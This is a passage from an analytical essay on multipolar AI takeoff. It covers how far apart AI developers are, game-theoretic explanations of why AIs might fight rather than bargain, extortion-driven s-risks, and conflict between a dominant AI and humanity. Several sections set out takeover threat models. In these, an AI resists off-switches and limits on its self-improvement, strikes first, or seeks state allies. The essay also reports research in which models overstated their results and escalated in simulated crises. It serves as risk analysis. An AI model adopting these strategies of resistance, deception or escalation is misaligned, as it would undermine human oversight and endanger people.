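| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 23 days |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | About 5 years |

Some of these gaps depend on what counts as catching up. The Soviet bomb of 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion. The Soviet Union did not test a two-stage design like the American one until November 1955, so the gap is three years if catching up means matching that design. The first American in space did not orbit the Earth, and the United States put someone in orbit ten months after the Soviet Union did. Measurements of AI have the same problem, because a follower can match the leader on one test and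 be far behind on another.

Even a four-year lead in fission bombs did not bring the United States world domination. In the comments on Grace's post, one reader thought it could have if the country had bombed Soviet cities while quickly building more weapons. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942.

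### How far apart are today's developers?

The easiest gap to measure is between *proprietary* models, which companies keep on their own computers, and *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

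This kind of lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Among the earlier releases that Raschka lists, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. The lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The follower will need the same amount of time to catch up only if it improves as fast as the leader did. By December the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368.

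Other methods give somewhat longer gaps. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, find a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, which matters more for a fight between AIs.

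The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even without meaning to, so the private figure may be more accurate.

These comparisons also roughly indicate the gap between the United States and China, since the best open-weight model is Chinese and the best proprietary ones are American. A Chinese company may, however, have a better model that it has not released. The gap of three to seven months is in line with the six months that Wildeford and Delaney gave for 2025.

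The leading American laboratories are closer together. In October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released at the start of September. Google had therefore matched a rival's model within two months, though that model was no longer the best.

### What unreleased models could hide

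A company can use a model internally for months before it sells access. If the leader waits longer than the follower, the real lead is longer than the public one:

real lead = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose the public lag is three months. If the leader holds its models back for four months and the follower releases its own after one, the real lead is six months. If both wait four months, the real lead is still three. Secrecy therefore hides a lead only by as much as the leader's delay exceeds the follower's.

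METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has had rare access to one laboratory, Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes scores for some of the company's unreleased models. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay calculated that two of these models were 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead of public models from the same dates. On a trend of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress.

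The three-week figure is reassuringly short, but it comes from only two models at one company. Anthropic also had METR remove most of the evidence that its investigators found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That explanation makes sense only if Anthropic believes it knows useful things its competitors don't. A lead in ideas might not show up in test scores until later.

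### How fast is AI improving?

A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. Doubling used to take longer. METR estimated in January 2026 that it had taken about 196 days on average since 2019, and about 131 days since 2023.

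The formula 2^(*L*/*d*) from the discussion of slow takeoff gives the leader's advantage for a lead *L* and a doubling time *d*. The table applies it to today's doubling time and then to two shorter, hypothetical ones.

| Lead | Doubling in 3.6 months | Doubling in 1.8 months | Doubling in two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 2.8 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | About 90 times |
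| 6.5 months | 3.5 times | 12 times | About 18,000 times |

At today's pace, a lead of four years and one month, which the United States had with the fission bomb, would amount to a factor of about 12,500, and the four-month gap between the first two satellites would amount to a factor of about 2.2. Past technology races are therefore compatible with either outcome, and the present size of the lead matters much more than the historical range.

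The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects every horizon equally doesn't change the formula's result, because the formula uses only the doubling time. Results still differ between methods. Mozilla uses a doubling time of 5.5 months for proprietary models, so its 4.4-month lag equals a factor of 1.74. With METR's latest doubling time, the same lag would equal a factor of 2.3.

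### Why 1.8 times the horizon is not 1.8 times the power

If the leader has a horizon of 27 hours, a rival three months behind has a horizon of about 15 hours. Both can usually finish a task that takes a person a morning. The leader has a clear advantage only on longer tasks, and that advantage matters only if something decisive, such as disabling a rival, requires one. This comparison also leaves out how many copies each side can run, what weapons and factories it controls, and how well it can defend itself. Two laboratories with identical models would be very unequal if one had ten times as many chips to run them on.

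A doubling is also not always the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that there is no scale for AI ability on which each extra unit is an equal gain, as each extra degree Celsius is for temperature. A small gain on a test could be a very large gain in what a model can do, or the reverse. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example in METR's data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

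METR's trend also comes from tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily mark the work, so developers can train models on it. Models do worse when the task calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

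Time horizons are lower still for ordinary work inside the laboratories. OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of about three hours for real research, roughly a ninth of METR's highest figure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate and finds that extrapolations of METR's trend are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict. If horizons double more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks, a three-month lead is worth less than the table suggests.

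### How much of AI research does AI do?

Bostrom expected the gap between leader and follower to widen after crossover, when an AI drives most of its own improvement. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It wrote more than 90% of the code contributed in September. At OpenAI, AI succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, double the rate in March. Its success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. On these figures, neither company has reached crossover, but both are moving towards it quickly.

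AI does much worse at producing new ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, and 15% after allowing for the extra time its training took. Fable's did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

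Newer models still fell short even though they had probably seen the paper during training, so carrying out an idea was difficult, as well as coming up with one. But this was a single research problem, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than those of a year ago would have.

An AI that cannot replace researchers can still make them much faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase.

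Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates what doubling the pace of AI progress would require. Progress comes from more computing power and better software. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Improving software takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the pace of software improvement without extra computing power takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty and for good ideas getting harder to find, Cotra guesses that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, while Anthropic's staff informally say 12.

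The effect on the leads depends on who else speeds up. Suppose a rival starts three months behind and keeps its old pace while the leader doubles its pace. After a year, the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the rival has made one, so the gap has grown from three months' worth to 15. No such gap is visible between Anthropic and OpenAI, which were level on Epoch's index a year after Anthropic's acceleration began. Either OpenAI has sped up by about as much, or Anthropic has far better models that it has not released. The two unreleased models that dprkay compared give little support to the second explanation.

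If everyone speeds up together, the effect is smaller but still favours the leader. Halving the doubling time squares the leader's advantage if the lead stays the same length in months. The advantage from a three-month lead then rises from a factor of 1.8 to 3.2. If the lead consists of hoarded ideas, Kokotajlo's correction applies, so the lead shrinks to six weeks and the factor stays at 1.8.

### Forecasts

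The newest forecasts predict a short takeoff. Cotra calculates that if faster AI progress leads to still faster progress, a simple extrapolation, which she calls naive, gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks full self-improvement could arrive in 2027 and sees no clear bottleneck. By comparison, Davidson's model put about four years between AI that can do a fifth of human work and significantly superhuman AI.

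A one-year takeoff would last four times as long as a three-month lead, which on Bostrom's comparison could favour either one project or several. A four-year takeoff would last sixteen times as long as the same lead, which would favour several.

There is less evidence about the number of leading actors. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that proprietary laboratories may pull ahead of open-weight developers by training continuously on feedback from their users. Companies that only publish their weights do not receive this feedback. That would leave fewer developers near the front, but it would not give Anthropic, OpenAI or Google a lead over the other two, since all three have plenty of users.

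### Which outcome do the numbers favour?

Current figures point to several AI powers rather than one. For one AI to pull away, Millidge argues, its doubling time must be much shorter than its lead. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the leading American laboratories are less than one doubling apart, and China is one or two doublings behind them.

At this pace, the leader would need a two-year lead to have a hundredfold advantage, and no publicly measured lead is close to that long. With a three-month lead, the doubling time would have to be about two weeks, and training a new model usually takes longer than that. However, the leader may not need a hundredfold advantage. If disabling a rival is quicker than defending against an attack, as it may be in cybersecurity, the leader could win with a much smaller advantage.

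The most likely way for the balance to shift is for one laboratory to automate its research some months before the others and keep the resulting models to itself. Rivals then couldn't use those models for their own research or train on their answers. From outside, this might look like a slowdown, because the leader's public models would stop improving while its private ones improved quickly. METR's regular measurements, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, would not show the private progress because they cover only public models.

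## Why would several AIs fight rather than bargain?

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational rivals can usually find a deal that each would prefer to fighting. They fight when they can't tell what the other would accept, or when they can't trust each other to keep a deal. AIs might eventually be much better than governments at solving both problems. But early in a takeoff, they may be able to start a war before they can prove their intentions.

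### The deal that both sides prefer

Suppose two AIs want the same resources, which are worth 100 in total. Each has an even chance of winning a war for all of them, and fighting costs each side 10. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10, or 40, to each side, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than 40.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that such a range exists under very broad conditions. If side A wins a war with probability *p*, and the costs of war to the two sides are *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ as shares of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between

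*p* − *c*ᴬ and *p* + *c*ᴮ

A stronger side gets more. If A had an 80% chance of winning and the losses from fighting were the same, it would get between 70 and 90. But the range is always as wide as the two sides' combined losses, so more destructive weapons should, by themselves, make a deal easier to find. The result assumes that the sides can divide the prize and that neither likes to gamble. An AI that preferred an even chance of everything to a guaranteed 60% might fight anyway.

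### Bluffing

Both sides may expect to win. If each puts its own chance at 70%, each expects 60 from a war after losses, and no split of 100 gives both of them 60. They cannot both be right, so comparing what they know should correct the mistake. But a weak side has a reason to claim it is strong, and a strong side may lose its advantage by explaining it. Before their war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and a good plan, but revealing these to convince the Russians would have helped Russia prepare.

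A side that judges its own odds correctly may still do better by risking war if it is unsure how much its rival would lose. Suppose the first AI thinks a war is equally likely to inflict losses of 2 or 30 on its rival. The rival would accept a demand of 52 in either case, but a demand of 80 only if its losses would be high. Demanding 80 brings the first AI 80 half the time and a war worth 40 the other half. That averages 60, so it does better by accepting a 50% risk of war. The rival can't prevent this by announcing that its losses would be low, because it would say so even if they would be high.

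AI developers already hide their best models from one another, which makes relative strength hard to judge.

### Deals that nobody would keep

Two sides that know everything about each other can still fail to make a deal. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce a promise of peace, neither can rely on the other to keep it. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

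In the example with a prize of 100, suppose that whoever strikes first wins 65% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth 55 to either side, after subtracting its cost of 10. Each side would need at least 55 to keep the peace, but the prize is too small to give both that much. No peaceful split is stable when striking first instead of second improves a side's chances by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, and here the improvement is 30 percentage points while the costs add up to 20. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model is an extreme case, because an attack permanently disables any rival that has no defence. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to cause wars alone, but smaller ones still narrow the range of possible deals.

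He thinks shifts in power have been a more important cause. Suppose two AIs share resources that yield 10 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war takes everything that is left. Each side still loses 10 by fighting. The stronger side has a 70% chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 60 to it, but its rival is catching up.

- If its chance falls by three points a year, a war next year would still be worth 0.67 × 90 − 10, or 50.3. Its rival can let it have this year's entire yield of 10, and waiting is then worth at least 60.3.
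- If its chance falls to 10% within the year, a war next year would be worth −1. The rival would no longer have to offer it anything, so waiting is worth no more than 10.

In the second case, the declining side attacks. Its rival might promise a generous share of future yields, but would have no reason to keep the promise once it was strong. Fearon stresses that the declining side may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the terms it will have to accept later. German leaders had this fear about Russia's growing power in 1914.

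The speed of the change matters because the rising side can hand over only so much before the balance shifts. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems. A slower takeoff may let more powers survive, but it also gives them more time to adjust their deals as power shifts, which could make each of them less inclined to attack.

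A rising power could also reassure its rival by giving away some of the sources of its strength, such as computer chips. This can backfire if the gift changes the balance too much, as it would if the rival used the chips to overtake the donor. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because Finnish leaders expected Stalin to use the advantage to demand more, and the two countries went to war.

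Fearon's remaining explanation is that some prizes cannot be divided, such as the Spanish throne, a dispute over which contributed to a war between France and Prussia. He finds this less convincing, because rivals can pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. But a lottery works only if the loser accepts the result, so it also requires a promise that both sides will keep.

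### Could AIs make better promises?

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that studies how to reduce s-risks from advanced AI, has published much of the work on this question. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes several things that AIs might be able to do but governments cannot. An AI could copy itself and let its rival inspect the copy. If full inspection would expose a weakness, the AIs could let their copies examine each other in isolation and report only what a deal required. They could also build a joint successor whose goal was to carry out the deal, like Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*.

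These methods may arrive too late. Clifton points out that early AIs may be able to start a destructive war well before they can redesign themselves or understand a rival's inner workings. Making a trustworthy successor could also take so long that an AI would fall behind its rivals. Even very advanced AIs might be too complicated to check, if the only way to learn how one would behave in a war was to run a simulation that takes a lot of computing power.

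Some evidence on whether AIs can understand each other comes from *open-source games*, where each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Ordinarily, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both submit the same program, and it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, both get 3. A player who submitted anything else would face a defector and get at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is a *program equilibrium*. Real rivals can't be expected to submit exact copies, so theorists have also designed programs that cooperate if they can prove suitable facts about the other's code.

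Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models to read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and revealing names, and 84% when they had scrambled every name. In a second experiment, copies of the Kimi K2 model wrote programs to play against each other and could read their opponent's previous program. Copies told to deceive did not score much better than their opponents.

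A 12% error rate that is acceptable in a game would be alarming in a peace treaty. The strategies were also short programs that fully determined each move. A neural network is much harder to read, and an AI might publish a peaceful program that doesn't control its weapons.

### Racing to commit

More credible commitments can also cause wars. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because only the other can now avoid a crash. But if both do it at the same moment, neither can swerve and they crash.

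Kokotajlo's 2019 post *The Commitment Races problem* generalises from this game. An agent that considers only the consequences of its choices gives in to threats it cannot change, and threatens others if it expects them to give in. Whoever commits first can therefore dictate terms, so each agent wants to commit quickly, before it has learned much about the others or thought carefully about what is reasonable.

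Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions are reasonable definitions of a fair deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

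Different definitions of a fair bargain can conflict. Suppose two AIs must divide 100 units and get nothing if they disagree, and one of them has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives 66.7 to the AI that can use everything and 33.3 to the other, so that each gets two-thirds of its maximum. If each AI has irreversibly committed to the definition that favours it, their demands add up to 116.7, so they can't agree and both get nothing.

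Honesty and perfect enforcement don't solve this, because each AI may commit before it learns what the other has done. In a simpler example that DiGiovanni gives in the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda for 2026, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may commit before either discovers the conflict.

One objection is that people rarely make devastating threats or carry them out. Kokotajlo replies that a person can't become vengeful for life simply by deciding to, whereas an AI might be able to by changing its code. Another objection is that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would see the risk of committing early. But an AI is under pressure to commit before it has done the thinking that would reveal that risk. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a way out for superintelligent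 AIs, but its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thought the proposal might keep slightly incompatible demands from leading to disaster.

Clifton suggests that AIs could agree in advance to bargain again if their commitments turned out to be incompatible. This would help if both AIs included such a clause in their commitments, though one might leave it out in the hope of getting better terms. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem, and nobody has observed one between powerful AIs.

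### What language models do in simulated conflicts

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had four language models play a simple game against copies of themselves. In each round, every player chose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The best result was attacking a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Each model played each version of the game 20 times, for 80 games per version.

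| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% |

In the basic version, wars nearly always began in the first round. Non-binding messages helped keep the peace. A known last round was disastrous because players have no future peace to protect in that round. Each player expects an attack then and so has a reason to attack one round sooner, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A takeoff might create similar pressure if everyone expected one side to win by a particular date.

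The players in this game could not divide anything, so the results show how models respond to fear and temptation, not whether they would fail to reach a good deal. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gave models more options. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, they announced an intention, then secretly chose an action, from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

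No model chose any of the eight concessions available, even the smallest. When one side took a nuclear-level action, a category that included threats and alerts, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models also bluffed much as Fearon's theory predicts. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at middle levels they exceeded its announcements 70% of the time. In every crisis about a rising and a declining power, models argued for acting before the balance shifted, though the scenario included a warning to the rising side that its opportunity might not return.

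Deadlines also changed behaviour. On a scale where 1,000 is full nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was 175 in crises without a deadline and 900 in crises with one. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through simulated accidents, which sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one.

Models look less warlike when they answer a single question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios written by experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time. Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers, more than any other model, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, at 1.9%.

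When the researchers asked a model each question about escalation five times, with the options in a different order, it gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the questions. So it is risky to infer from any of these experiments that a model has a settled tendency to fight or make peace. But the experiments do give us reason not to assume that AIs will find a peaceful deal just because one exists. Newer models may behave differently, and an AI with aims of its own might bargain more carefully than a model playing a president.

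### From threats to s-risk

Most wars, however terrible, would not be s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk is most concerned about s-risks that begin with extortion. Suppose one AI cares about preventing suffering, perhaps because its developers gave it humane values. A rival that is indifferent to suffering could threaten to create vast numbers of suffering digital minds unless it gets more resources.

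If the threat works, nobody suffers and the rival gets the resources it demanded. The danger is that the threat fails after the rival has bound itself to carry it out. Suppose the rival demands 20 units of resources, expects the target to give in nine times out of ten, and would lose 5 units by carrying out the threat. Its expected gain is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 5, or 17.5, so it has good reason to make the threat despite a 10% chance of catastrophe. The amount of suffering matters to the rival only because a worse threat may be more likely to work.

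If the target would never give in, making the threat would be worth −5 to the rival, and a rival that knew this before committing itself would not make it. If the target commits to refusing while the rival commits to punishing refusal, their commitment race ends in suffering. Clifton warns that small improvements in AIs' ability to make believable commitments could make things worse overall by encouraging more threats.

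Suffering could also come from AIs that want to harm each other. If each of the two AIs dividing 100 counts every unit its rival gets as a loss of half a unit to itself, the range of deals that both prefer to war shrinks from 40–60 to about 47–53. If each counts the rival's gain as a full loss, no deal is better for both than war. Clifton thinks pure spite is unlikely, but notes that training AIs to outperform opponents, rather than to do well, could reward it. The Center on Long-Term Risk now studies how spitefulness, sadism and a desire to punish emerge in language models.

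*Surrogate goals* are a proposal for making failed threats harmless. Developers would design an AI to respond to threats of some harmless action, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it responds to threats against what the developers value. If a rival then threatened to simulate clouds and bargaining failed, the rival could carry out its threat without harming anything the developers value. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, according to the charity's history in *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

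Surrogate goals are an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) defines this as a change to the agents' bargaining strategies that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair, and none of them loses bargaining power, so even selfish AIs have a reason to accept. But they might already have made commitments that rule it out, and they need some way to verify the change. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studied commitments that others can check only afterwards, and found that even telling whether a safe Pareto improvement exists can be computationally hard.

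Experiments have just begun. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests whether models respond to surrogate threats as they previously did to ordinary ones. It also tests whether the change makes them more likely to give in to pointless threats, which would be a serious drawback for any AI that has to bargain.

None of this evidence gives a probability for an s-risk. Drescher guesses that s-risks are 1 to 10% as likely as a multipolar takeoff, reasoning that one failure to coordinate could start a war, and that an AI with perhaps 1% of the others' power could cause that failure. The second point is more plausible for threats than for conquest, because an AI too weak to win a war might still be able to create a lot of suffering.

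The guess depends heavily on what we assume at each step. If several powers have a 50% chance of serious conflict, 40% of such conflicts involve threats of mass suffering or a wish to cause it, and someone acts on them half the time, the overall probability is 10%. If each step has a 10% probability instead, the result is 0.1%. No experiment has measured any of these figures for powerful AIs, so the mechanism is a good reason to take the risk seriously but a poor basis for choosing between 10% and 0.1%.

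### Do more powers mean more war?

Two powers form one pair that could go to war, while five powers form ten. If each pair had an independent 5% chance of war in a given decade, the chance of at least one war would be 5% with two powers and 40% with five. In reality, the chances are not independent, because powers form alliances and an attacker may have to face several opponents at once.

Chupilkin's three-player games show a similar effect. The rate of war was 65% with two players and 81.3% with three. If the two players had attacked independently, a 65% rate would mean that each attacked about 41% of the time, and adding a third player who attacked equally often would raise the rate to about 79%. The players' choices were not fully independent, since both attacked in about half of the two-player wars, so this calculation probably overstates the effect of simply adding a player. Chupilkin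 also found that models with two opponents wrote more about their vulnerability and the need to strike first.

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether several great powers are more dangerous than two. Kenneth Waltz thought two great powers were safer than several, because they have fewer opportunities to fight or misjudge each other. Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued that arms races are less likely to lead to war when there are several powers. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) reviews the evidence and reports that more wars happen in multipolar periods, but that these are more likely to be civil wars and small conflicts than wars between great powers.

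The historical record is thin because most of history has been multipolar, which leaves few other periods for comparison, and researchers disagree on how to classify them. Three analyses put the year 1919 into three different categories. Europe's great powers kept a fairly stable peace for much of the century after 1815, but the First World War also began in a multipolar Europe. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but millions of people died in Korea, Vietnam and other wars in which the two supported opposite sides.

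The Cold War is an especially doubtful guide to what two AI powers would do, because nuclear weapons made a great-power war so destructive that, by Fearon's reasoning, almost any deal was better. AI could also make a deal better than war if every side could retaliate after an attack, but it could make war more attractive if the first to strike could disable its rivals before they responded. Two AI powers that could disable each other this way could be in more danger than five that could all retaliate.

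## Can a single dominant AI still be in conflict?

A conflict needs at least two parties, so an AI that nobody can oppose isn't in one. During the takeoff, however, an AI or an AI-armed state may have to fight humanity, or rivals who see that it is about to win, and afterwards it could split into factions. It might also have opponents beyond Earth, though this is far more speculative.

### Could humanity be the other side?

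The case for preferring a single winner assumes humans are too weak and badly coordinated to be much of an adversary. That may be true against a superintelligence, but an AI has to pass through weaker stages first. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers AIs that are roughly as powerful as humans and have goals that conflict with ours. Such AIs could carry out cyberattacks, drone attacks or bioterrorism. He leaves out much stronger AIs because theories of war apply to them no better than to people stepping on ant-hills.

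Goldstein thinks Fearon's conditions for war would be unusually common between AIs and people. Scores on AI tests don't translate into odds of winning a war, and the two sides have no past war to learn from. People might also be overconfident if they think of AIs as tools that could never fight back, and so might refuse any deal the AI would accept.

Trust would be hard to establish because the AI would be growing stronger. People would want an off-switch and a limit on how far the AI could improve itself, and it would have reasons to resist both. Any compromise would change who was likely to win the next dispute. Goldstein compares this to bargaining in 1967 over the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground gained a military advantage.

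Rendall and colleagues add that people could probably stop a hostile AI only before it reached superintelligence. If the AI expected them to try, both sides might want to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. The AI might also look for allies. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its source code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. A dispute between one AI and its developers could then become a war between AI-armed states.

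Such a war could also be hard to limit. Human armies sometimes spare cities, avoid poison gas or stop at a river, partly because each side has similar things to lose. But an AI might have no civilians or cities of its own, its data centres might be inside human cities, and biological weapons would not harm it. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore benefits from holding back only if it thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to do the same.

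A single dominant AI can still be in conflict with people for as long as they are able to fight back. That period might last days in a fast takeoff and years in a slow one. A slow takeoff gives people longer to notice and correct a dangerous AI, but it also leaves more time for a war with it.

### Does weakness prevent suffering or only shorten the fight?

Once an AI is far ahead, a long war becomes unlikely, but people aren't necessarily any safer. Suppose the AI has a 99.9% chance of taking everything, and each side would lose 0.1% of the total in a war, whoever won. By Fearon's formula, the AI would reject any deal that gave it less than 99.8%, so people could keep at most 0.2%. The AI would also lose very little by refusing any deal, so whether people survived would depend almost entirely on its goals.

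Being much weaker than an AI gives people some protection against extortion, the route to s-risk that most concerns the Center on Long-Term Risk. An AI that can take what people have gains nothing by threatening them. An AI that is strong but not yet dominant might still make threats, because people would control power stations and chip factories that it needed. A dominant AI could also cause suffering without any conflict, as a by-product of its other aims.

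Much weaker states have still fought the United States, the only great power after the Cold War. In *Unrest Assured*, the political scientist Nuno Monteiro compared this period with earlier ones. A great-power year is one year for one great power, so six great powers have six great-power years in each calendar year. The first two rows of the table are Monteiro's, and the last recalculates his figures by decade.

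| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–89 | One, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of great-power years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power, per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |
| Wars involving a great power, per decade | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

Monteiro's explanation is that a small state threatened by the only great power has no other great power to turn to. It may not know what the dominant power will tolerate, so it may build up its own forces or test the limits, and the dominant power may respond with war. In a summary of his later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro (2013) adds that these wars place a relatively small burden on the United States, which removes one reason to avoid them.

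Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, replied that the 59% figure was "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He considered the years since 1990 the most peaceful since the seventeenth century by most other measures, including a person's chance of dying in organised violence. The last row of the table partly supports him, because wars involving a great power were more frequent when there were several great powers. The two positions are compatible, since a single great power can fight often while the world overall suffers less from war.

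The comparison with AI is limited because nuclear-armed states can deter the United States, so it cannot overrule everyone. Monteiro excludes from his theory any power that controls how all other states behave abroad, which is close to what an AI would have to do to bring about a unipolar outcome. His evidence therefore suggests that an AI with a large but incomplete advantage would have frequent, one-sided conflicts, but it gives no reason to expect wars once the advantage is complete.

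### Why might rivals attack before anyone wins?

In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that a rapid takeoff could create the kind of commitment problem Fearon describes. A state about to outmatch the rest of the world would soon have no retaliation to fear, so a rival might decide that its best option was to fight now. Cotton-Barratt calls this "fundamental instability" because no peaceful arrangement would be in everyone's interest.

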